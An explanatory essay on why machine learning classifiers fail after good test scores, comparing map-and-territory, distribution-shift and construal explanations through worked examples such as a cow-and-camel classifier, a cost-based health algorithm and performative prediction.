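# Why machine learning models fail when the world differs from their training data: map and territory, distribution shift and construal

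## Training, testing and deployment, and what an explanation of failure must do

In machine learning, computer programs derive their rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. One common type is the classifier, which assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually test a classifier on examples that weren't used to train it. Some classifiers pass this test and then do badly in deployment, or actual use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an anecdote about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars using images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on other images from the engine. It failed badly in a real car because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

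Several explanations of such failures are in circulation. To compare them, one first needs to know what training and testing do establish.

### Fitting and testing a classifier

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to pick out tasty papayas by their colour and softness. The newcomer tastes some papayas and writes down the colour, softness and taste of each. These records are the training data. Colour and softness form the input, x, and taste is the label, y. A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every possible x, including those of papayas nobody has tasted.

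Fitting a classifier means searching a set of candidate functions for one that makes small errors on the training data. A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures its error. The simplest one gives 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong label, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training changes them step by step in whatever direction lowers the average loss.

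A model with a low training error can still fail on new examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorizes the label of every papaya in the sample and labels all others "not tasty". It makes no mistakes on the sample, but in their example half of all papayas are tasty, so it is wrong half the time on new ones. To detect this kind of failure, called overfitting, developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit candidate models on the training set, choose one using the validation set, and measure its error on the test set, which they used in neither earlier step.

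The test error is an estimate of a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the risk. Risk is the expected loss on a case from a stated distribution, where a distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and labels of each kind turn up:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a randomly drawn input with its label, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions for test error to be a valid measure of this quantity. The test data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and each case must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The last condition is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

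When the conditions hold, a test works like an opinion poll. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n test cases, the test error lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the model, so the guarantee is the same for a large neural network and a simple rule.

The guarantee covers the distribution that the test cases came from. Anyone who uses the test score to predict performance in deployment also assumes that the cases there will come from the same distribution. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) lists violations of this assumption among the threats to valid claims in machine learning.

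Ordinary practice makes such violations hard to see. Developers tend to collect one pool of data, shuffle it and split it, so the two parts resemble each other even if data outside the pool are different. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it destroys the information about how handwriting varies from one source to another, and data are not shuffled this way in nature.

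In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) split their data by location instead. They used photographs from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from the same locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Testing only at the familiar locations would have revealed only the lower figure. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the dataset with photographs from the Serengeti to study recognition across regions.

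### Finite data and inductive bias

A test can only assess a rule that a learner has already chosen, and the training data alone never determine which rule that is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show this with bowls of oatmeal. The task is to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These three yes/no features allow eight kinds of bowl. If the training data cover six of them, the other two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the data perfectly. Any of the four labellings could be the true one. Whichever one a learning algorithm selects, it will be right about both unseen bowls in one of these four cases, right about only one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case.

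When several generalisations fit the data equally well, something besides the data has to decide between them. This is called inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins, 1995). The bias may be a restriction that people impose, as when the papaya taster considers only rules that mark out a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. It may also come from the structure of a network or from the procedure that adjusts its numbers. Philosophers know the problem from Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Past observations always fit several patterns, so advice to extend the pattern into the future is useless unless it specifies which one.

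David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every algorithm does equally well on unseen cases if one averages over all possible ways of labelling them, giving each the same weight. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because equal weighting amounts to assuming a world in which the next label is a coin toss, however many examples have come before. They accept a weaker claim, that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other algorithm would. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets compress well, whereas almost all datasets drawn at random under equal weighting do not, and that even GPT-type language models with random, untrained settings are biased towards simplicity. This bias should therefore help with many real problems, but it won't necessarily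 pick out the rule that people want, since the colour of a landscape may well be simpler to detect than the outline of an animal.

### Cows, camels and two cues

In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, a network learns from photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

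Later writers sometimes treat the story as an experimental result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. Their experiments used camera-trap pictures of animals, and cows appear only in an opening illustration. In it, a commercial labelling service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture, but did not include that label in its top five for two pictures of cows at the seaside. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned the story into artificial data with two cues, which are properties of an input that a model can use to predict the label. One cue represents the animal and the other the background.

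A still smaller version is enough to work through by hand. Each photograph has two yes/no cues. Its shape cue is either cow-like or camel-like, and its background is either pasture or desert. Cows and camels are equally common. In the training data the shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases (distance or an awkward angle spoils the rest), and the background agrees with it in 95%. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so a cow in the desert is no more likely to have a misleading outline than a cow on a pasture. Out of 2,000 photographs, the expected counts are these:

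| Shape | Background | Cows | Camels | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow-like | pasture | 855 | 5 | cow |
| cow-like | desert | 45 | 95 | camel |
| camel-like | pasture | 95 | 45 | cow |
| camel-like | desert | 5 | 855 | camel |

The first count is 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.95, and the others follow in the same way. The cues agree in 1,720 photographs, where the answer is hardly in doubt, and conflict in the other 280. Of the 140 photographs that combine a cow-like shape with a desert, 95 show camels and 45 show cows, so the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a camel, as the background suggests. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 1, the desert multiplies the odds of a camel by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the cow-like shape divides them by 0.90/0.10 = 9.

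In every row, the best answer is the one that the background alone would give, so combining it with the shape brings no gain. A classifier that follows the background errs in 5% of cases, and one that follows the shape errs in 10%. The background rule is a success by the standards of the previous pages. It does not overfit, since more photographs from the same source would only confirm it, and a held-out test would put its error near 5%. A developer who compared the two rules on a large enough test set would choose the background rule, but someone who wanted to detect cows would still call it the wrong rule.

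Suppose we change the numbers slightly, so that every outline is clear, every cow stands on a pasture and every camel in a desert. Only two rows of the table now occur, and four rules fit them without error: follow the shape, follow the background, answer "cow" only if both cues point to a cow, or answer "cow" if either does. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules. The classifier's inductive bias now determines whether it follows the background, whereas in the 90-and-95 version the data favour the background. With real photographs, both the data and the inductive bias probably matter, because photographs contain far more than two cues and most combinations never occur in training.

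### What an explanation of failure should deliver

Suppose the classifier mislabels cows on sand. Saying that it failed to generalise describes the failure without explaining it. An explanation should show why the model failed on these photographs and not on the ones from the pasture. It should also predict new failures, for instance that the model will label camels on grass as cows, and suggest a remedy that works if the explanation is right. The explanation of the roadside detector's failure meets these criteria well. It attributes the difference between the detector's results in the engine and on the road to a single texture, predicts trouble on real roadsides with other textures, and suggests training on a greater variety of textures.

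Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply the criterion about remedies to learners that do badly on the test itself. They advise finding the cause of the error before choosing a remedy. If no rule in the candidate set is good enough, a larger or different set may help, but more examples will not. If the sample is too small, more examples will help, but a larger set of rules will not. The cow and camel classifier fits neither description, because its candidate rules include the shape rule and the background rule would still score best with an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

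The higher error at new camera-trap locations is harder to explain. If unfamiliar backgrounds caused all of the increase, cropping the pictures to the animal should remove most of it. Beery and colleagues tried this, and the error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error at new locations was still more than double that at familiar ones. On this evidence, background explains at most part of the gap, and even that is uncertain because cropping also removes the need to find the animal. Beery and colleagues also considered whether a different mix of species was a cause, but thought this unlikely because the overall mix was similar at both sets of locations.

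Remedies are harder to use as tests of an explanation because they also depend on conditions of their own. Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, trains on data from several environments, such as one country where 80% of the cows stand on pastures and another where 90% do. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, so it should reject the background, whose link to cows changes between countries. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that the misleading correlations have to vary across the training environments. If 95% of cows stood on pastures in every country, the method would have no variation to use, and its failure would not be evidence that the background played no part in the model's errors.

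There are three explanations for why a model fails after a good test score. The first is that a model is a map and not the territory, a simplified picture that fails where it omits or distorts something that matters. The second, distribution shift, is that inputs and labels occur in use with different probabilities from those in training. The third, construal, is that the model takes its inputs to be something other than what people take them to be. For example, it might treat what people see as a picture of a cow as a picture of a pasture. "Construal" is an umbrella label for related views in psychology, philosophy and machine learning, which have no single founding text.

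## The map and the territory

Explaining model failure in terms of maps draws on the saying "the map is not the territory". It comes from Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950), a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and founded a school of thought about language called general semantics. People now apply the saying to almost any kind of model, including trained ones, but they usually leave out the second half, where Korzybski says that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

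### Korzybski's statement and its second half

Korzybski first made the comparison in December 1931, when he read *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* to the American Mathematical Society. He imagined a territory where Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order, and a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. Someone who travelled by this map would waste effort and, in an emergency, might be seriously harmed.

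Korzybski drew four propositions from the example. A map's structure may be similar or dissimilar to the territory's. If the structures are similar, they share their logical characteristics, so Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw both on a correct map and on the ground. A map is not the territory. Finally, an ideal map would contain a map of itself, a map of that map, and so on endlessly. He used "structure" to mean relations and order, and he held that knowledge can consist only of structure, because only structure links words to things.

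Korzybski's book *Science and Sanity* (1933) makes its two main points in one sentence, saying that a map is not the territory but that a correct map has a similar structure to the territory, which makes it useful. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a post on the map historian's blog Mapping as Process, traces how later writers dropped the second point. S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor who popularized general semantics, restated the propositions in 1939. His version keeps the point that a map is not the territory and adds that a map does not represent all of a territory, but it leaves out similar structure. Many people have since quoted Hayakawa's version as Korzybski's.

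The two versions direct attention to different faults. The map with Paris in the wrong place leaves out none of the three cities, and it misleads because it gets a relation wrong. A reader of Hayakawa would ask what a failed model omitted, whereas a reader of Korzybski would ask which relation it got wrong. The roadside detector from the game engine fits Korzybski's version better. It relied on a relation between a texture and the roadside that held in the engine and did not hold on real roads. His version also accounts for the detector's success inside the engine, where the relation was correct. It leaves open which territory a model's structure should match, the collection of training pictures or the world outside it. (On one view, the probability distribution behind those pictures is itself only a map.)

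### Bateson, Box and the rationalists

In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture in memory of Korzybski, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) asked what passes from the territory to the map. He answered that differences do, such as differences in altitude or vegetation. A perfectly uniform region would appear on the map only as a boundary. Even a piece of chalk contains infinitely many differences, and the senses select very few of them.

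Bateson then asked what the territory is. A mapmaker works from what reached the eye or the measuring stick, which is already a representation. Pushing the question further back only produces more representations, so "the territory never gets in at all". In a footnote, he restated this in terms of the steps through which information passes. At each step, the state before it is a territory and the state after it is a map.

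The footnote is the more useful version for machine learning because it lets developers look for a fault one step at a time. A camera turns light from a cow into pixel values, a person looks at the picture and labels it, and training turns many labeled pictures into a network's parameters. In the cow and camel example, the fault arose in training, when the classifier learned to rely on the background, even though the pictures also showed the animals' outlines and every label was correct.

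A neural network can also be the territory, with an explanation of its outputs as the map. Rémy Demichelis (2024) discusses attempts at such explanations in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* He recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as their empire and later generations find it useless. An explanation that reproduced the whole network would be useless for the same reason, so explanations have to leave things out. Demichelis also repeats a legend that Korzybski's saying arose after a machine gun missing from a map killed soldiers under his command. That story is about an omission, unlike the example of the three cities.

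Statisticians have their own version of the saying. George Box (1976) argued that since all models are wrong, a scientist cannot obtain a correct one by elaborating it, and should look for an economical description instead. He also advised scientists to worry selectively, about whatever is "importantly wrong", since it makes no sense to be concerned about mice "when there are tigers abroad". The best-known wording, that all models are wrong but some are useful, came later. Mark van der Laan has called this slogan "complete nonsense", according to a contributor to Amstat News (2015) who disagrees with him. Van der Laan assumes only what he knows about how the data arose, and a model that assumes no more than this may be incomplete without being wrong.

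Box's advice to look for the important errors is hard to follow when the only evidence is a test set from the same source as the training data. On that test set, the rule that tells cows from camels by their background has an error of 5%, which looks minor, and the developer has no pictures of cows on beaches that would reveal how serious the flaw is.

The saying is also common on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI safety research. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published an essay collection called *Map and Territory*. *The Map Is Not The Territory*, a short wiki article on the Alignment Forum, describes the map as a person's beliefs, held in patterns of neurons. Changing a belief does not change the thing it is about, so nobody can move a ball across a field by believing it is already there. The article adds that the map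 is also part of the territory, because brains are part of the world and have causes like everything else. This advice is about people's own beliefs, and applying it to a trained model requires a further argument.

### Three claims in one saying

People who quote the saying may mean that a representation is distinct from the thing it represents, that every representation omits something, or that people mistake the representation for the thing.

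Every model is distinct from what it represents, even a model that never makes a mistake. A perfect forecast of rain is still not rain. So this distinctness cannot explain why one model fails and another succeeds, or why the same model fails on a beach and succeeds on a pasture.

The claim that a model leaves things out is about the model. It too is true of every model, but some omissions affect the answer and others do not. An explanation of errors can therefore start by asking which omissions affect the answer, as long as it also allows for distortions such as the misplaced Paris.

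The claim of confusion is about the model's users. They can mistakenly treat a test score as evidence about kinds of cases the test did not contain, or treat a quantity they have recorded as if it were the one they care about. Box had something similar in mind when he warned scientists against falling in love with their models, as Pygmalion did with his statue. These mistakes are subtler than literally taking a map for the countryside, which nobody does. Mapping as Process quotes the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who wrote in 1933 that he had never heard of even a drunken driver making that mistake and trying to get somewhere by crawling across the paper.

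Confusing the map with the territory explains why people deploy a faulty model and keep trusting it, but usually not why the model is faulty. If the developers of the roadside detector had known that it was tracking a texture, they would have kept it out of the car, but it would still have made the same errors on photographs of real roads.

### The argument premise by premise

As an explanation of failure, the metaphor amounts to this argument:

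1. A trained model is a map of some part of the world.
2. Every map omits or distorts something.
3. A model fails in the cases where what it omits or distorts matters to the answer.

The conclusion is that a model which fails in deployment does so because it has omitted or distorted something that matters there.

Few people would object to the second premise, apart from those who share van der Laan's view. The third premise may be empty. If we can tell that an omission matters only by seeing the model fail, then "it failed because it left out something that mattered" means little more than "it failed". The premise has content only if someone can say what matters before seeing the errors. For example, we know that a road map can leave out the depth of a river without harm because we know what drivers do. What matters depends on what the map is for, and the construal account develops this point.

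A model's omissions do not fully explain why it fails after scoring well on a test. A classifier that ignores the outlines of animals also ignored them during the test, and still scored well. The omission must therefore have been harmless in the test but harmful afterwards. This could be because the cases in use differ from those in the test, which is the explanation by distribution shift, or because the test measured success at something other than what people wanted.

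### Whether neural networks represent anything

Philosophers of science disagree about whether deep networks (those with many layers) represent anything in the way a map does. The first premise seems uncontroversial because engineers routinely call trained networks models and speak of the representations inside them.

Phillip Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, describes the start of a dispute over whether neural networks can be scientific representations. Florian Boge doubted in 2022 that they can, arguing that their inner structure lacks the conceptual content needed to reason from a part of the model to a part of the world. Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that this demands too much. Toy models are highly simplified and bear little resemblance to their subjects, but they still represent those subjects because scientists interpret the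 models in suitable ways.

Eamon Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, attributes part of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the word "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity inside a system that affects what the system does, and networks obviously contain such patterns. The argument about maps relies on the relational sense, in which a representation stands for something outside itself, as a scale model stands for a bridge.

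Duede holds that networks do represent relationally, because people take the input and output values to stand for features of a particular system, such as someone's height in centimetres or weight in kilograms. But nearly every term in a linear regression has a meaning we can state, and the same is not true of what lies between a network's input and output. In this respect a network is closer to a lattice gas automaton, a model physicists have used for flowing liquids, in which time advances in steps and everything happens on a grid. The automaton captures the overall flow, but it would be a mistake to read the grid as a description of what fluids consist of. Duede concludes that scientists are entitled to treat networks only as highly idealized models.

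Duede thinks several arguments for a richer view fail. One is that each layer builds more abstract concepts out of those in the layer before. Researchers trained a network to predict the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements). They found that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers reflected interactions between elements, and they took this as a sign that the network had learned chemistry. Duede objects that this reading assumes what it should prove, that the layers have chemical content at all. At most, each layer represents the previous one. A photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting, even if it preserves much of the information about the orchard. Here Bateson's series of maps continues inside the network, and the later maps may not preserve what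 the earlier ones showed.

Another argument that networks have concepts appeals to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. Duede argues that the highlights show which regions affect the model's accuracy but not how the model represents them, so highlights on an eagle's beak and white head don't establish that the network has a concept of a beak. He also considers the idea that contents are spread over the whole network, so that every unit helps to represent everything. In that case, each unit's role changes whenever someone retrains the network, even on the same data, so there is little reason to expect any unit to have a fixed meaning.

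Kieval is stricter about what counts as representation. On what he calls substantive accounts, a model represents its target through a relation such as similarity, which its users set up by assigning parts of the model to features of the target, as mapmakers do in a legend. People who apply standard networks run the calculation and read off the answer without making such assignments, so on these accounts the networks do not represent. On deflationary accounts, people need only be able to draw justified conclusions about the target from the model. But one detailed version requires users to interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target, and standard networks fail that condition. They count as representations only if any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another does, and Kieval worries that this would make the concept trivial.

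Kieval's solution is to look at how designers build a network. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, contains a constraint that encourages its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance by way of a third. Such choices build knowledge of the subject into the model's inductive bias. They give scientists some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if nobody can identify that structure by inspecting the network. Kieval would therefore count some purpose-built networks as representations, but not a general-purpose network applied to a scientific problem without regard for what scientists already know about it.

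Researchers might supply the missing legend afterwards by probing a trained network for features that people recognize. Kieval answers that such methods mainly explain the model. They can show that a network uses a piece of information without giving people a representation they can use to reason about the world. This objection seems weaker for a developer investigating a failure than for a scientist studying proteins, because the developer wants to learn about the model, and a partial legend would help with that.

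The first premise of the argument about failure holds in a modest form. A network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, and its answers about them can be wrong, which is enough to make the network a faulty map. But a traveller can compare a paper map with the ground feature by feature before setting out, and developers cannot compare the inside of a general-purpose network with the world in this way. The omissions they can most easily identify in advance are in the inputs and the labels.

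### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much damage a label can do. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra-care programmes meant for people with complex medical needs. The algorithm took one year of insurance claims, without information about race, and predicted how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Cost was a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one the designers wanted to predict.

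The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital for the years 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

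The model predicted cost well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attributed mainly to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and doctors interact. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

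In the notation of the previous section, let C be a patient's cost and N the patient's need, on a common scale. Testing estimates the first of these two quantities, and the hospital cares about the second:

R_cost(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), C)]

R_need(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), N)]

Both averages are over the same patients. The first can be small while the second is large, even with no distribution shift between training and deployment. A larger test set would only have confirmed that the algorithm predicted cost well.

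Obermeyer and colleagues also tested a remedy by training new models on the same data with different labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% were when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In another trial with the algorithm's manufacturer, a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Since only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that it was the source of the bias.

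The algorithm was a fairly accurate map of cost, but people used it as a map of need. The model's omission caused harm because its users made this mistake, since the same scores would have been harmless if an accountant had used them to forecast spending. Replacing cost with a count of chronic conditions does not fully solve the problem, because medical records contain only the conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. People who rarely see a doctor may still appear healthier than they are.

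### Predictions that change what they predict

A map of mountains leaves the mountains where they are. Some predictions alter their own subject, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has forecast a traffic jam. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical treatment of such cases. They let the distribution of cases depend on the model in use. If D(f) is the distribution that results when people deploy the model f, then its performative risk is

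PR(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(f)

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the distribution it brings about, so retraining on new data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

An example adapted from their paper shows that these can differ. Half the pupils at a school have good marks, and 70% of them pass the final exam, compared with 30% of the other half. The school trains a model on past results and gives the model's forecasts to the teachers, who encourage the pupils with high forecasts and neglect the rest. Suppose the pupils' pass rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 5 points their forecast is above 50%, and falls by 1 point for every 5 points it is below.

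The first model, trained on the old data, forecasts 70% and 30%. Once teachers act on these figures, the pass rates become 74% and 26%. A model retrained on the new results forecasts 74% and 26%, and the rates move to 74.8% and 25.2%. Each round of retraining cuts the gap between forecast and outcome to a fifth of its size, and both settle at 75% and 25%. These forecasts are stable because they exactly match the pass rates that result when teachers act on them.

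The stable forecasts are not optimal. Let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The stable forecasts have an average loss of 0.1875. If the school forecasts 83.3% and 16.7%, the pass rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. These forecasts are wrong by nearly 7 points, yet the average loss falls to 0.1833. The less accurate forecasts score better because they push the pass rates of the two groups further apart, which makes each pupil's outcome easier to predict.

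Retraining does not always converge as it does here. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. The constant ε limits how far the distribution moves for a given change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If people react too strongly to the predictions, retraining may never converge because each new model shifts the distribution again.

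The metaphor fits these cases only in part. The Alignment Forum article notes that scribbling on a map does not change the territory, but at the school, changing the forecasts changes the pass rates through the teachers. The article's other lesson, that the map is an object inside the territory, fits better. So does the ideal map in Korzybski's fourth proposition, which he took from the philosopher Josiah Royce. Mapping as Process recounts that Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on English ground. The map would have to include a copy of itself, which would include a smaller copy, and so on, with the copies converging on a single point. Retraining at the school similarly converges on 75% and 25%. But one could not tell from the metaphor alone whether the series would converge, or that a worse map could get a better score.

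### From a metaphor to a list of limitations

The study of the health-care algorithm meets all three criteria for an explanation of failure. It traces the errors to patients whose costs are low for their state of health, implies that other groups with poor access to care would also score too low, and supports a remedy that reduced the bias. All three results depend on knowing that the label was cost and that cost understates the need of patients with poor access to care. Someone who knew only that the algorithm was a map would have had no more reason to suspect the label than any of the inputs.

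The difficulty is clearer with the cow and camel classifier. Its failure on the beach could be blamed on omitting the animal's outline, but it also omits the horns, the time of day and nearly everything else in the photograph, and the metaphor gives no reason to single out the outline. The failure could equally be blamed on not omitting the background. Either explanation can be given once the errors are known, but neither would have helped a developer predict trouble with beaches. The comparison with a map is also misleading because, as Demichelis points out, a map belongs to a single territory, whereas a concept applies to many cases, each with its own peculiarities. People expect a classifier to work on photographs from new places, though they wouldn't expect a map of Saxony to work in Poland.

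Momin Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, tries to make the general warning specific. He starts from the sayings of Box and Korzybski and complains that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how their models are wrong. His hierarchy consists of four decisions that people make, often without noticing, when they apply machine learning to society:

| Decision | What it costs, according to Malik |
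|---|---|
| Use numbers instead of qualitative study | Work with proxies in place of the things of interest, and lose sight of what events mean to people |
| Use probability models instead of other mathematics or simulation | Treat the world as fixed entities with properties, and favour averages over individuals |
| Aim at prediction instead of explanation | Produce models that give unreliable insight into causes and are sensitive to changes and reactions |
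| Evaluate by cross-validation | Risk too favourable an estimate of how well the model will generalize |

Cross-validation means splitting the available data several times into training and testing parts and averaging the results. Malik argues that the order of the decisions matters because problems in earlier ones carry over to later ones. If the numbers are poor stand-ins for what people care about, careful prediction and testing won't fix them. He illustrates the loss at the first step with hospital records of a birth, which give the baby's weight and vital signs but nothing about what the birth means to the family.

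The failures described so far fall into different rows. The health-care algorithm's problem arose at the first decision, which was to use cost as a proxy. The problem with the school's forecasts arises at the third, because teachers react to them. The camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues illustrate the fourth. Pictures from one camera resemble each other, so a test at familiar locations overestimates performance elsewhere. Malik attributes cross-validation's inflated estimates to unmodelled dependencies of this kind. He also pairs the limitations with remedies. Qualitative research can clarify what a proxy leaves out, causal analysis can make predictions more robust to change, and a randomized trial can replace an inflated estimate with a direct measurement.

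Malik's hierarchy improves on the bare metaphor because it gives developers a list of places to look and a reason to begin at the top, but it still lists only types of failure. He mostly sets aside which data go into a model, including whether some groups are missing from them, and concentrates on social applications, where he thinks the limitations are most severe. The hierarchy would have prompted a hospital to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need, but somebody still had to compare the scores with the medical records to learn that the algorithm was passing over Black patients.

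## Distribution shift: definitions and arithmetic

Let P(x, y) be the probability that input x occurs with label y in training, and let Q(x, y) be the corresponding probability in deployment. A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

This definition of distribution shift covers harmless changes as well as disastrous ones. Researchers narrow it by splitting the joint distribution into parts and asking which part has changed.

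### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is the mix of labels, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the label.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. (Statisticians call input variables covariates.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become far more common, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that covariate shift also arises when the training data contain too few of some inputs because they are expensive or difficult to collect.

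Covariate shift does not always harm a model. According to lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University, it hardly matters if the model's estimate of P(y | x) is very accurate. But most models only approximate this relation, and they do so best where training inputs are plentiful. For example, a straight line can closely fit a short stretch of a curve but miss the rest.

In a label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) mentions preventive measures that make an infection rarer without changing the signs of illness in those who have it. Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. If 30% of a clinic's patients have influenza, then 77% of those with a fever have it. If that share falls to 3%, only 20% of those with a fever have it. Influenza is then no longer the best guess for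 a patient with a fever, although 80% of influenza patients still have one.

In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. The notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of influenza from internet searches. It eventually stopped working because the relation between the number of people searching for certain words and the number with influenza changed.

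Some writers use "concept shift" only when P(x) stays the same. Others use it for any change in P(y | x). By that broader definition, the clinic has both a concept shift and a label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that covariate and label shift can also coincide. If every animal had an unmistakable outline and camels became more common, the mix of outlines and the mix of labels would both change, but P(y | x) and P(x | y) would stay the same.

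### The cow and camel classifier after a shift

In the training data for the cow and camel classifier, the shape cue agreed with the label in 90% of photographs and the background in 95%. Now suppose we use the classifier in a region where farmers keep both animals on both kinds of land. The background agrees with the label in only 50% of photographs there. Shape still agrees in 90%, and as before, cows and camels are equally common and the two cues are independent given the label.

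Out of 2,000 photographs from the new region, each combination of cues accounts for 500. A cow-like shape on a pasture, for instance, occurs in 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 450 photographs of cows and 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 photographs of camels. The shares before and after the move are these:

| Shape | Background | Share of photographs in training | Share in deployment | Cows among them in training | Cows among them in deployment |
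|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow-like | pasture | 43% | 25% | 99.4% | 90% |
| cow-like | desert | 7% | 25% | 32.1% | 90% |
| camel-like | pasture | 7% | 25% | 67.9% | 10% |
| camel-like | desert | 43% | 25% | 0.6% | 10% |

The background rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is chance level, while a rule that follows the shape stays at 90%. Both the distribution of inputs, P(x), and the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), have changed. We can make these changes one at a time to see how much each contributes.

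In training, the background rule is right in 855 of 860 photographs when the cues agree and in 95 of 140 when they conflict. Agreeing cues make up 86% of the photographs:

0.86 × 855/860 + 0.14 × 95/140 = 95.0%

Now change only the mix, so that the cues agree in half of the photographs:

0.50 × 855/860 + 0.50 × 95/140 = 83.6%

Then change the meaning too. The background rule is now right in 90% of photographs with agreeing cues and 10% of those with conflicting cues:

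0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50.0%

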